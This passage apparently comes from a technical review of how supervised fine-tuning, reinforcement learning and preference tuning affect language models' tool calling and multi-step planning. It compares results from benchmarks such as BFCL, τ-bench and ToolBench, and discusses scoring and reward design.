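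Other differences may have held GRPO back in the 2026 study. Both earlier teams told the model to write out its reasoning before each call, but Laskar and colleagues' prompt does not. When Zhang and colleagues dropped this instruction, their 7B model's score fell from 84.8% to 81.9%. That drop was larger than GRPO's lead over SFT in their matched experiment.

The reward also matters, and researchers disagree about which kind is best. Zhang and colleagues got better results from an all-or-nothing reward than from partial credit. Qian and colleagues found the reverse. Replacing detailed partial credit with an all-or-nothing score for the call lowered their BFCL scores by 1.6 to 9.5 points, depending on the model.

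In *MATCH*, Liu and colleagues tried both rewards on the same 7B model with ToolRL's 4,000 examples. The model scored 53.9% on BFCL V3 with the all-or-nothing reward and 57.7% with ToolRL's partial credit, close to the original result. It scored 59.6% with their own reward, which gives credit for arguments only if the tool is right, and 62.9% when they also selected training examples near the limit of the model's ability. The choice of reward and examples therefore changed the score by nine points, with the same method, model and pool of examples. On API-Bank, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 60.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 62.5%.

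A single reward setting, such as the one in Laskar and colleagues' main results, is therefore not a very good guide to what reinforcement learning can achieve. But *MATCH* can't settle how reinforcement learning compares with SFT, because it repeats ToolRL's SFT scores.

### Practising on invented tasks

Reinforcement learning also lets a model practise without a ready-made dataset. In Tool-R0, a method by Acikgoz and colleagues, one copy of a model writes tasks for another to solve. Each task consists of a request, a list of tools and the correct call. If none of the solver's eight attempts matches the writer's answer, the writer gets no reward for difficulty, because the task is probably faulty. In each of three rounds, the trained writer produced 10,000 tasks, and filters kept 2,000 for the solver to learn from.

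The average score over five tests roughly doubled for the 1.5B model and for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which went from 15.5% to 30.6%. Two 3B models gained only about 4.5 points each. The smaller models typically stopped improving after the third round, and the team did not test any model above 3B, so the method may do little for a model that already calls tools well.

Tool-R0's lead over models trained with SFT on existing datasets depends on one test, Seal-Tools, where it scored 83.0%, about 10 points above the best of them. On the other four tests it averaged 38.4%, compared with 39.4% for the model fine-tuned on ToolRL's examples and 39.1% for the one fine-tuned on ToolACE. Still, training on invented tasks worked about as well as training on curated ones.

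The team describes its method as "zero data", but the developers still guided it by specifying each task's subject, number of tools and number of calls. Without such constraints, the writer kept producing similar tasks. It also mattered that the writer continued to learn. The solver averaged 41.7% with a writer that never improved.

To explain the results, Acikgoz and colleagues measured how closely each training set resembled the five tests, and Tool-R0's invented tasks came closest on average. If that explains Tool-R0's success, the tests were more familiar to it than to the models trained on existing datasets.

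### How far scoring choices can move the results

Many of the differences between SFT and GRPO are smaller than the effect of choices that papers rarely report. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* measured several of these on BFCL's multi-turn conversations, without changing the models:

| Choice | Effect on the multi-turn score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Up to about 3 points |
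| Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation | 2 to 5 points |
| Presenting the history as separate messages, not as one long user message | 6 to 8 points |

The better system prompt described earlier had a larger effect than any of these. It raised Qwen3-4B's score from 22.7% to 37.2% before any training, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 39.4%. A paper that compared the trained model with the original 22.7% could have reported a gain of almost 17 points, most of it from the prompt. ToolRL used the single-message format, so its multi-turn scores are probably lower than they would be with the other format.

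Single-turn scores were much steadier in this audit, and the better prompt raised Qwen3-4B's by only about one point. But they still vary widely between papers. On BFCL's non-live requests, untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 66.0% in ToolRL, while Zhang and colleagues report 86.5% in one table and 73.9% in another. The prompt is the most likely cause. With live requests included, their GRPO model scores 7.9 points higher than the first of their two baselines and 17.3 points higher than the second.

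The audit also found that training data affected transfer even when the method stayed the same. Reinforcement learning on about 700 multi-turn conversations from ToolACE lowered Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score from 22.7% to 15.9%. The team suspects noisy examples, and also found that these conversations resembled BFCL less than those in its later, more successful training run.

On ACEBench, a separate test of tool use, the first trained model scored 66.0%, barely above the untrained model's 65.4%. The team then started again with 6,000 examples instead of 2,600 and a shorter limit on prompt length, and the new model scored 77.5%. Because the team made these changes after seeing the first result, the second score is probably somewhat optimistic.

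## What does preference tuning change in tool use?

Preference tuning on ordinary answers can greatly improve a model's conversation while barely changing how accurately it calls tools. A model described as "aligned" may have been trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons between chat answers but none between tool calls. Preference tuning on tool decisions, such as which call to make next, seems to improve tool use more, but few studies separate its effect from that of other training used alongside it.

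### Preferences about general answers

In Olmo 3 Instruct, a public example, the SFT data included 227,579 tool prompts, about a tenth of the total. The DPO data had about 260,000 prompts on chat, mathematics, code, safety, science and other subjects, but Ettinger and colleagues list none on tool use. Reinforcement learning then used chat, mathematics and code. Any change in tool use after SFT was therefore a side effect of training on other tasks.

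The team used models to create the preferences instead of collecting them directly from people. For many pairs, it simply treated an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For others, GPT-4.1 judged answers from several models.

The table shows the scores after each stage. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to measure chat quality. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, which the model could answer using web search. LitQA2, described earlier, consists of questions about scientific papers.

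| Model | Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 7B | BFCL | 48.9 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| 7B | SimpleQA, with tools | 74.2 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| 7B | LitQA2, with tools | 38.0 | 43.3 | 38.2 |
| 32B | AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 32B | BFCL | 57.0 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| 32B | SimpleQA, with tools | 82.3 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
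| 32B | LitQA2, with tools | 47.6 | 53.3 | 55.6 |

DPO roughly doubled the 7B model's chat score but raised its BFCL score by only 0.7 points. It raised the 32B model's chat score by 27.5 points and its BFCL score by 1.6 points.

SimpleQA scores improved more than BFCL scores at both sizes. The final 7B model answers only 3.3% of SimpleQA questions without tools, so better recall of facts probably doesn't explain the difference. DPO may have improved how the model searches, reads pages or states its answer. Much of this wouldn't show up in BFCL scores, because BFCL mostly tests calls and their effects, not written answers.

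The LitQA2 gains are less reliable. The evaluation used only 75 questions, so the 7B model's gain of 5.3 points amounts to four questions, and a score near 40% has a standard error of almost 6 points. The 7B model's gain also disappeared after reinforcement learning, whereas the 32B model continued to improve.

The scores before and after DPO come from the same model, so they are fairly good evidence that chat can improve a lot without function calling improving much. They can't show that preference tuning is useless for tools, because the preference data included no comparisons of tool calls.

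The results also can't show that learning from comparisons caused the changes. SFT on the preferred answers alone might have produced some of the same gains, but the team didn't train a second copy that way. The team also chose the DPO checkpoint from runs with different learning rates and amounts of data, partly through informal "vibe tests". A difference of a point or so on BFCL could easily come from that choice.

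Adding tool prompts to the preference data might not have raised the BFCL score, since Ettinger and colleagues found that adding more code prompts lowered the model's code scores. How much the two answers in a pair differed mattered more. In development, training on pairs from uniformly strong models gave an average score of 55.4 on a set of general tests, no better than the team's older preference data. Including weak models and rejecting the worst answer raised the average to 57.4. For tool use, this suggests that the two responses need to differ clearly in the tool decision itself.

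### Making a pair from a tool decision

Suppose the customer asked for 19 January or the nearest free day, and the change tool reports that the 19th is full. The assistant might now search for free dates or refund the booking. To find out which is better, a developer can save the state of the booking system, let the assistant try each step from there and continue to the end, then check the results. If only the search leads to the right booking, the developer labels the search as preferred and the refund as rejected. DPO then trains on only those two steps, not on the rest of each attempt.

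Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, used this method on a model with 30 billion parameters. They first gave it SFT on 30,395 verified trajectories, then built preference pairs from the model's own decisions in simulated environments:

1. The model attempts a task, always choosing its most probable output.
2. The collector keeps up to ten decision points from this attempt and samples two alternative steps at each.
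3. It restores the environment to its state before the decision, carries out an alternative, and lets the model finish the task.
4. A program checks every requirement of the task.
5. If one step led to full success and another to failure, the two become a pair.

A task can require 21 complete attempts, and the whole process produced 1,150 pairs of responses. Each response averages about 70 tokens and follows a context of about 3,340 tokens, so the training concentrates on a very small part of each task.

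The label can still be wrong about the step. Suppose the assistant could find the booking equally well by account or by email, but happens to write the wrong date later in the attempt that began with the email search. Training on the pair would teach it to avoid searching by email. Yuan and colleagues continue each alternative only once, so they can't average out these chance errors. Their labels do reflect which steps this particular model can continue from successfully, which is arguably what its developers need to know.

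Chen and colleagues take preference pairs from search trees, while RISE, DiaTool-DPO and When2Call build training around what the user wants.

### What 1,150 pairs added

SFT produced most of Davinci-Tool's improvement, and DPO added a few points on some tests.

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench retail | 68.7 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| τ²-Bench telecom | 36.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
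| BFCL multi-turn: base | 43.0 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| BFCL multi-turn: long context | 36.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 |
| BFCL multi-turn: missing function | 17.0 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| BFCL multi-turn: missing parameter | 25.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| MCP-Atlas, 89 tasks | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

The gain on BFCL is very uneven. After DPO, the model got a net 17 more of the 800 multi-turn items right, with 16 of that gain in the category where the user leaves out a necessary value. On items with a missing function, it got three fewer right. The gain in the first category may be because guessing the value usually fails, so pairs labelled by outcome directly teach the model not to guess, which SFT examples can't do.

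The other gains are small, at seven tasks in the retail domain and three on MCP-Atlas. Yuan and colleagues tested several mixtures of SFT data but ran no comparable experiment on the preference step, such as giving the model more SFT on the preferred steps alone. The results therefore don't establish that the rejected steps were necessary, but they are encouraging evidence that a small number of pairs can help. For comparison, *TOUMAII* offers 4.5 million tool-calling pairs.

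### Treating the expert's step as the right one

Running every alternative to the end takes a lot of computation and needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) avoids both by starting from recorded expert trajectories. At each step, the model being trained proposes four next actions, and the method discards any that it can't parse or that match the expert's action. The expert's action becomes the preferred response, and the most probable remaining proposal becomes the rejected one. The method runs nothing in the environment, and it collects new mistakes from the model as training proceeds.

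This method can penalise a good alternative, such as searching by email when the expert searched by account. A reward for matching a reference call can do the same.

Chen and Yuille also varied the format of the training data. The same action might appear as a JSON call in one example and in a different format, or with renamed tools, in another. Some examples also add an earlier mistake and its correction to the history. Because these changes could help without preference data, they tested them with SFT alone. The table gives success rates for two sizes of Qwen3.5 on StableToolBench, a more reproducible version of ToolBench, and on the retail part of the original τ-bench.

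| Training | StableToolBench, 2B | StableToolBench, 9B | τ-bench retail, 2B | τ-bench retail, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 65.2% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| SFT | 57.1% | 78.5% | 18.0% | 21.7% |
| SFT with varied formats | 83.4% | 92.2% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| GRPO | 85.0% | 88.6% | 32.1% | 40.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9% | 94.1% | 35.2% | 41.4% |

On τ-bench, varied formats added only about 2 points to the 9B model's score, and the preferences added nearly 18 more. The resulting score is about as good as GRPO's, since the difference is smaller than the variation across three runs. Each training step took only 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO.

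On StableToolBench, it is less clear which change caused the gain. Adding varied formats to SFT raised the 2B model's score from 57.1% to 83.4%, training with preferences but without varied formats raised it to 88.0%, and combining the two raised it to 90.9%. Either change alone produced most of the gain, so their contributions overlap heavily. The varied formats helped most when the researchers altered the test, for example by renaming tools. On the altered tasks, the model trained with preferences scored 85.5% with varied formats and 76.6% without.

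Other ablations show that the method depends on SFT. Without SFT beforehand, the model scored zero because its calls were unreadable. Agentic-DPO also keeps an SFT term in the loss during preference tuning, and removing that term lowered the 2B model's score from 90.9% to 72.5%. This fits the likelihood displacement described earlier, because the SFT term keeps pushing the probability of the expert's action back up.

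The experiments also provide some evidence that comparing single steps works better than comparing whole trajectories. ETO trains on pairs of complete trajectories, one successful and one failed. At 9B it averaged 20.9% on τ-bench, slightly below ordinary SFT, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs. Like GRPO's uniform credit, a whole-trajectory comparison does little to identify the one bad step. But ETO did better with the smaller models, reaching 32.6% at 4B, so it isn't consistently worse than SFT.

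Preference tuning may also carry over better to unfamiliar tests. Chen and Yuille trained a 9B model on ToolACE and tested it on BFCL V3. On live requests, SFT lowered its score from 56.1% to 51.5%, while Agentic-DPO raised it to 57.2%. The experiment didn't include SFT with varied formats, so format variety may explain some of the difference.

Another limitation, shared with SFT, is that the model trains only on situations the expert reached. Davinci-Tool's pairs come from the model's own attempts, so they can also include situations that follow its mistakes.

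### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

*TTPA* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs from variations within a single tool call. The method finds tokens where the model is nearly undecided. For example, if the model gives "19" a probability of 0.40 and "20" a probability of 0.38, the method tries both and produces two versions of the call. It then scores each version for six types of error: unreadable format, a wrong tool name, a missing argument, a wrong argument name, a wrong type and a wrong value. The version with the better score becomes the preferred one.

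This focuses training on the kind of small difference that determines whether a call works. But it finds mistakes only where the model has low confidence. If the model gives the wrong date a 95% probability, the method never tries the right date at that position.

Huang and colleagues built 8,550 preference pairs from 114 tools and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The model's average score on one part of ToolBench rose from 46.3% to 86.0%. On BFCL, its score rose from 84.2% to 87.5% when the prompt offered one tool, but fell from 83.3% to 82.4% when the prompt offered several. Its score for recognising when a tool was relevant rose from 77.8% to 94.5%, but these scores fit a test with only 18 items, which would mean the model got three more items right.

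The experiment's "ablation" compares only the original model with the fully trained one, so it can't separate the effect of the preference pairs from the effect of exposure to the new data. The large ToolBench gain also started from an unusually weak baseline. The untuned Qwen model scored 50.0% on the standard version of that test, compared with 74.5% for untuned Llama 3.1 8B.

When researchers do isolate the preference step, the gain can be very small. In *RaTA-Tool* (Mattioli, Turri and colleagues, 2026), a model describes the kind of tool a request needs, and a search system picks the tool with the closest description. SFT raised the 7B model's accuracy from 28.4% to 67.7%, and DPO then raised it only to 69.1%. DPO added half a point to the 3B model's accuracy and made the 7B model slightly worse on requests that included an image.

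The way Mattioli and colleagues made their pairs may be part of the reason. For each request, they sampled five descriptions and preferred the one that ranked the correct tool highest. They chose the rejected description at random from the other four, so it could be just as good as the preferred one. This would weaken the contrast that Ettinger and colleagues found so important.

### Can a judge tell from the final answer?

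A program labelled most of these tool pairs, whereas preference tuning for chat traditionally relies on people or reward models. A rater who sees only "Your booking is now on 19 January" can't tell whether it is true. Seeing the tool calls helps, but the rater must then check the booking number and date against the search results and know what each tool does.

Evidence about reward models supports this concern. *ToolRM* (2025) introduced FC-RewardBench, a test of whether reward models can judge tool calls. General reward models trained on human preferences about text often missed key aspects of successful tool use. Reward models trained on pairs of tool calls did better than both language models acting as judges and much larger general reward models. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from the general models' training data rather than their size. However, the test measures only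 reward models, and people who can see the calls may judge them better.

In a related objection to judging whole trajectories, Huang and colleagues argue that people and language models tend to overlook small errors and apply vague criteria, which makes their preferences noisy. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training on both kinds of judgment.

For Llama 3, Meta had already switched from comparing complete conversations to comparing single messages. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), human annotators compared two possible assistant messages in the same context and could edit one if both had major problems. Editing matters for tool calls because if one message moves the booking to the 20th and the other refunds it, the model can't learn what it should have done just from the annotator choosing the less harmful one.

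The annotation also became harder as the model improved, moving from single-turn tool use to longer dialogues, and then to tasks with several steps and data analysis. Annotators have a fair chance of spotting a bad argument or a misread result. They are less suited to judging choices whose value becomes clear only later, such as which of two reasonable searches will find a booking. Trying both options and checking the outcomes is more informative in those cases.

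Developers want more from a tool-using model than success at the task. ToolAlign, a 2024 dataset, applied the aims of helpfulness, harmlessness and autonomy to tool use. Harmlessness needs a separate judgment because an assistant that carries out a harmful request perfectly might get full marks on a check of the final state.

ToolAlign's examples cover only part of that problem. *AgentAlign* (2025), a later agent-safety project, says they were adapted from existing tool-use and red-teaming data, with tools that mainly retrieve information. *AgentAlign* built simulated tasks in which harmful requests involve many actions that change something. For the travel company, ToolAlign's examples would be closer to looking up a booking than to refunding one, so a model trained on them would get little practice with the calls that can do the most damage.

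## Which training improves planning over several steps?

Training on a model's own choices seems to improve planning more than copying expert trajectories does, but most studies show only a higher final score, which can also come from better recall, better chart reading or clearer answers. Evidence of better planning has to come from the tool calls themselves, such as fewer wasted steps or a sensible change of plan after an error. Only a few results meet that standard. Preference pairs from failed search branches reduced wasted steps, SFT followed by reinforcement learning improved chains of chemistry calls, and SFT examples with more reasoning before each call led to better use of tool results.

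### Why copying runs into trouble in long tasks

Suppose the travel assistant needs ten calls to rebuild a trip, and gets each one right 95% of the time if all the earlier calls were right. It then makes all ten correctly in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰). In the other 40%, it has to continue from its own mistake, such as a hotel booked for the wrong night. If the SFT examples included no such situation, a second mistake becomes more likely, a problem researchers call compounding error.

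Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, trace the problem to the SFT loss, which covers only the situations that the expert reached. They argue that in other situations the model chooses actions at random and drifts further from the expert's path. "Random" is probably too strong for a language model, which can still draw on its pretraining.

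### Learning from the failed branches of a search

ToolBench's own model, ToolLLaMA, was trained only on the paths in ChatGPT's searches that reached an answer. Chen and colleagues also used the failed paths to train TP-LLaMA.

Chen and colleagues built preference pairs from the points where the successful path branches. Suppose ChatGPT, asked to change a booking's date, first tried a refund, then went back and tried a hotel search, then went back again and looked up the booking, which led to an answer. The booking lookup is the preferred step in two pairs, with the refund as the rejected step in one and the hotel search in the other. Chen and colleagues extracted 69,393 pairs and trained LLaMA-2-7B with SFT on successful paths, then with DPO on 8,202 of the pairs.

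| LLaMA-2-7B on ToolBench | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ended with an answer | 53% | 65% |
| Ended with an answer, tasks with tools from several categories | 35% | 61% |
| Passed by a judge model (gpt-3.5-turbo-16k) | 29% | 36% |
| Passed by a judge model (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) | 50% | 53% |
| Average search steps | 32.1 | 22.6 |

The first two rows count any attempt that ends with an answer, unless the answer contains a word such as "sorry". A model can raise that figure just by giving up less often, and Chen and colleagues observed that TP-LLaMA tends to offer partial answers where ToolLLaMA gives up. The gain was smaller when a judge model checked whether the answer resolved the request. Both judges also passed failed attempts at tasks they classified as unsolvable with the available tools.

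The drop in search steps is better evidence of planning. These models also search a tree when tested, so a good first choice leaves fewer branches to explore. DPO also cut the number of steps by 18% to 33% for three other base models. Each average includes only the tasks that the model finished, so the averages may cover somewhat different tasks.

In one published example, a user asked for award-winning films and related people from Vimeo, plus a link to a YouTube video, while all the Vimeo tools were down. The SFT model kept calling the Vimeo tools and gave up after exploring eight paths. TP-LLaMA tried two Vimeo tools on its successful path, then switched to the YouTube tool and returned the link.

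More training data did not always help. In one trial with about four times as much SFT data and five times as many pairs, the 61% result in the table fell to 36%, possibly because of overfitting. The labels are also imperfect, since ChatGPT may have abandoned a good step after a later mistake.

### Comparing whole trajectories

DPO can also compare complete trajectories, but its derivation relies on a term that cancels only because both responses share a prompt. Two trajectories have different histories after the first call that differs, so the terms for those histories don't cancel.

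Shi and colleagues' method, DMPO, changes the penalty that keeps the model near its reference. The usual penalty compares the two models' choices in each situation. DMPO compares how often each model reaches a situation and takes a given action there, which leaves a single constant for the whole task. It also adjusts for length, so the constant cancels even if one trajectory is longer. The loss is

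L = − log σ( β Σₜ φ(t, T⁺) hₜ⁺ − β Σₜ φ(t, T⁻) hₜ⁻ )

where hₜ is the log-ratio for the action at step t, counting from 0, and T is the number of steps. The weight is φ(t, T) = γᵗ(1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ), and developers choose γ between 0 and 1. For a five-step trajectory with γ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.48, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. With γ = 0.9, they are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16.

The loss therefore gives the most weight to early steps, where a mistake has the most time to compound. This works much better for an assistant that starts by opening the wrong booking than for one that searches perfectly and then writes the wrong date, because the last step has the smallest weight.

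The team tested DMPO on a simulated shopping site and on simulated science experiments, where the score depends on how many subgoals the model completes. All scores below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Training | Shopping | Science, familiar tasks | Science, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| PPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| ETO (DPO on whole trajectories) | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
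| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

ETO accounted for most of the improvement over SFT. DMPO's new loss added 0.039 on the familiar science tasks and less than 0.01 on the other two tests. DMPO was also more robust than DPO when the rejected trajectories were long and contained many repeated actions.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gain over SFT to less compounding error, but they infer this from the final scores and did not count how often a model recovered from a mistake. ETO's advantage may depend on the environment, because it did no better than SFT with a 9-billion-parameter model in the τ-bench experiment described earlier.

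### One trained model against a tree search

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, tested whether training can replace search altogether. Each of their 200 chemistry test questions needs two to six tool calls, and later calls often use earlier results. To find a compound's molecular weight, for example, the model looks up the compound's number in a database and then passes that number to a second tool.

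An earlier system, CheMatAgent, explores a tree of possible calls for each question. It uses one model to choose tools, one to fill in arguments and two to score progress. Dariani and colleagues trained a single model that reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues, without searching over alternative calls. They trained it first with SFT on the reference chains of calls, then with GRPO, using an F1 score as the reward. This score combines the share of reference calls that the model made with the share of its own calls that were in the reference.

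| Model | Method | Right tools (F1) | Right tool results (F1) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tree search | 90.8 | 81.1 | 67.3% |
| | Untrained, no search | 85.6 | 76.9 | 54.0% |
| | SFT | 93.5 | 87.2 | 65.5% |
| | GRPO | 92.1 | 86.6 | 60.0% |
| | SFT, then GRPO | 95.8 | 88.9 | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tree search | 92.5 | 85.4 | 72.2% |
| | Untrained, no search | 51.3 | 35.6 | 24.5% |
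| | SFT | 94.8 | 88.2 | 69.5% |
| | GRPO | 94.5 | 87.1 | 62.5% |
| | SFT, then GRPO | 95.9 | 89.7 | 64.0% |

The score for tool results is a fairly good measure of planning, because one wrong value early in a chain spoils the calls that depend on it. On this measure, the single model beat the tree search with both base models. But some of its lead probably comes from the prompt and the way the model interacts with the tools, because untrained Qwen scored 85.6 for tool choice in Dariani and colleagues' setup and 50.6 in CheMatAgent's.

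Most of the improvement came from SFT. GRPO alone scored lower than SFT alone on every measure in the table, and GRPO after SFT added between 1.2 and 2.2 points to the scores for tools and results. With Llama, adding GRPO after SFT improved the calls slightly but lowered the share of right answers from 69.5% to 64.0%, a drop of 11 questions out of 200 that may be partly due to chance. The GRPO reward depended only on the calls, whereas each SFT example ended with a complete answer.

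The reward also had to discourage unnecessary calls. When the team rewarded only the share of reference calls that the model made, the model averaged 18.3 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference solutions. About half of these calls were repeats, and in 97% of attempts the model used up its budget without answering. With F1 as the reward, the average fell to 3.06 calls.

Dariani and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning taught the model to repair errors. In their example, a tool rejects a misspelled argument name, and the model reads the error message and repeats the call with the right name. The reference chains contain only successful calls, so the model can't have copied the repair from them. But the paper gives one example and no repair rate, and an untrained model might have made the same correction.

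### Why multi-step training can collapse

In the chemistry study, all three base models (the third was Qwen3-4B) made at least about 74% of the right tool choices before any training. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) started from much weaker models in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*. They trained two small Qwen models on 300 of the multi-turn tasks in BFCL V3 and tested them on the rest.

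| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| SFT | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| GRPO | 0% | 1.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.3% | 0% |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| The same, plus SFT on written reflections | 25.8% | 19.5% |

GRPO alone destroyed what little ability the models showed, because it made a handful of special markers far too probable. These markers open a tool call or end a turn. At first, stray markers appeared in ordinary replies. Later, the 1.5B model would open a tool call and immediately end its turn.

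The models had not lost the ability to call tools. On ACEBench, the collapsed 1.5B model scored zero when the test used the call format from training, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model. With a different format it scored 24.8%, close to the untrained model's 26.0%. This evidence covers only simple tasks. On ACEBench's multi-turn tasks, every version of the model, including the untrained one, scored zero in the different format, so the test can't show that any planning ability survived.

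Alternating the two methods was the most stable approach. Whenever all of a model's attempts at a task failed, the team added the reference solution to the next round of SFT. In one variant, the SFT data also included another language model's reflections on the attempts. Both variants kept the models from collapsing, but the two 1.5B models scored only 8.8% and 12.0% on ACEBench, which uses a different format, apparently because they had learned only one way of writing calls.

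Helping the model during its attempts did not work. The team tried giving it hints during a task and removing them before the update, and also tried replacing some attempts with expert trajectories. No model trained either way scored above 1.5%. These results come from two very small models and 300 tasks, so they may not apply to models that start out stronger.

### Expert trajectories without hints

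PACT, a method by Du and colleagues, keeps expert trajectories out of the attempts entirely. The model attempts each task from the ordinary prompt, as it will after training. The expert trajectory enters only during the update, in two ways:

- The training program recalculates how probable each token of the attempt is with the expert trajectory in the context, and uses these probabilities for the ratio ρ in GRPO's objective. The attempt keeps the advantage it earned without help.
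- An extra SFT loss trains the model on the expert's reasoning and calls. It covers less and less of the reasoning as training goes on, and gives the calls a smaller and smaller weight.

The program skips both for a random 40% of tasks and makes an ordinary update instead, so that the model doesn't come to depend on a trajectory it won't have later.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. ToolHop questions require several tool results, and the average also includes a third benchmark, FTRL. MatchTIR is a reinforcement learning method that assigns credit to each turn separately.

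| Training | BFCL multi-turn | ToolHop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 31.9 | 25.9 |
| SFT | 22.6 | 30.3 | 22.7 |
| GRPO | 22.0 | 34.5 | 26.9 |
| MatchTIR | 24.4 | 47.5 | 32.7 |
| PACT | 27.5 | 49.6 | 35.8 |

PACT also uses MatchTIR's way of assigning credit. Of the 8.9 points that separate PACT from GRPO, 5.7 therefore come with the finer credit and 3.1 with the expert trajectories. SFT on the same trajectories made the model worse overall, so whether they help depends on how they are used in training.

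In a version without the ordinary updates, Du and colleagues removed parts of the expert trajectory from the context. The FTRL score was 33.2 with the full trajectory, 31.1 without the expert's tool calls and 25.9 without the tools' replies. The replies may matter more because they contain facts that the model can't work out. All of this is evidence of higher final scores, but BFCL's multi-turn score and ToolHop's answers don't show whether the model chose a better order of calls or recovered from more errors.

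### When a model learns to stop using its tools

A model can reach a good final score by using its tools less. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built three SFT sets for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. It had one tool for zooming in on part of an image and another for running Python code. Each set had 2,000 trajectories, 500 of which used no tools. The other 1,500 each contained one tool call in the first set, two or three in the second, and four or more in the third. The sets were similar in total length.

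All three models then received the same GRPO training, with a reward based only on the final answer. The team tested them on 6,431 questions about charts, mathematics and other images, and made tool use optional.

| Calls per tool-using example | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after GRPO | After GRPO, tools disabled | Questions with tool use after SFT | Questions with tool use after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
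| 1 | 59.3% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| 2 or 3 | 47.4% | 67.7% | 70.6% | 58.5% | 20.8% |
| 4 or more | 43.5% | 66.2% | 68.9% | 50.6% | 5.4% |

The three models reached almost the same final accuracy in very different ways. The model trained on the longest chains of calls nearly stopped using tools. Before GRPO, it scored 43.5% with tools available and 63.5% without them, so avoiding them was a quick way to increase its reward. In the end, the first model did equally well without tools, and the other two did better without them.

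### A rule for how tool use changes

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of reinforcement learning on a single question. Let p be the probability of one particular attempt, R its reward (1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong) and A the overall success rate. Their starting point is the same kind of update as in the RLHF solution above, which multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the reward and then rescales. In very small steps, this gives

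rate of change of p = (R − A) p

so right attempts become more likely and wrong ones less likely. Now let I be the share of attempts that use tools, C their success rate and D the success rate of attempts without tools. Tool-using attempts that succeed make up a share IC of all attempts. Adding up the changes over every tool-using attempt gives

rate of change of I = IC − AI = I(C − A)

The overall success rate is A = IC + (1 − I)D, so C − A = (1 − I)(C − D). Therefore

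rate of change of I = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use grows during training if attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them, and shrinks if they succeed less often. This holds however well or badly the model uses tools overall.

For example, suppose a model uses a tool in half of its attempts at a chart question, and succeeds in 40% of attempts with the tool and 60% without it. Tool use changes at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.05, so over a short period of 0.1 units of training time, it falls from 50% to about 49.5%. Meanwhile, the success rate of the tool-using attempts rises at a rate of C(1 − C) = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the model gets better at using the tool while using it less.

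If this training continued indefinitely, tool use would fall to 40% and stay there, because both success rates would approach 100% and the difference between them would disappear. That 40% is the share of initially correct attempts that used tools, 20 out of 50 in this example.

The rule predicts the direction of the change better than its size. If the model trained on four or more calls was right as often when it answered directly as when tools were disabled, the pooled scores roughly imply that 24% of its tool-using attempts succeeded. The rule would then predict that tool use levels off near 28%, but it fell to 5%. One likely reason is that the rule treats each question separately, whereas a real update on one question also changes what the model does on others. Hu and colleagues describe the analysis as idealised and not an exact account of GRPO.

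### More reasoning before each call

The three SFT sets had similar total lengths, so the examples with more calls had less reasoning before each one. The average was 623 tokens per call in the first set, 302 in the second and 161 in the third. Hu and colleagues suspected that the model trained on the third set had learned to call tools without learning why.

To test this, they ranked the trajectories in the third set by how much reasoning preceded each call on average and kept only the highest-ranked ones. They repeated the data in the smaller sets so that each model was trained on about the same amount of text, then applied the same GRPO training to each.

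| SFT examples from the set with four or more calls | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 66.2% |
| 720 with the most reasoning per call | 67.9% |
| The same 720, with about half of that reasoning cut | 65.9% |
| 320 with the most reasoning per call | 69.8% |
| 320 at random | 66.7% |
| Random, but matched for source, tools, number of calls and length | 68.4% |
| Most reasoning in total, same amount of text | 65.2% |

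Training on 320 of the 2,000 examples gave a better result than training on all of them. The gain averaged 2.1 points across three training runs (69.6% against 67.5%), smaller than the 3.5 points in the table. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, gained 1.7 points.

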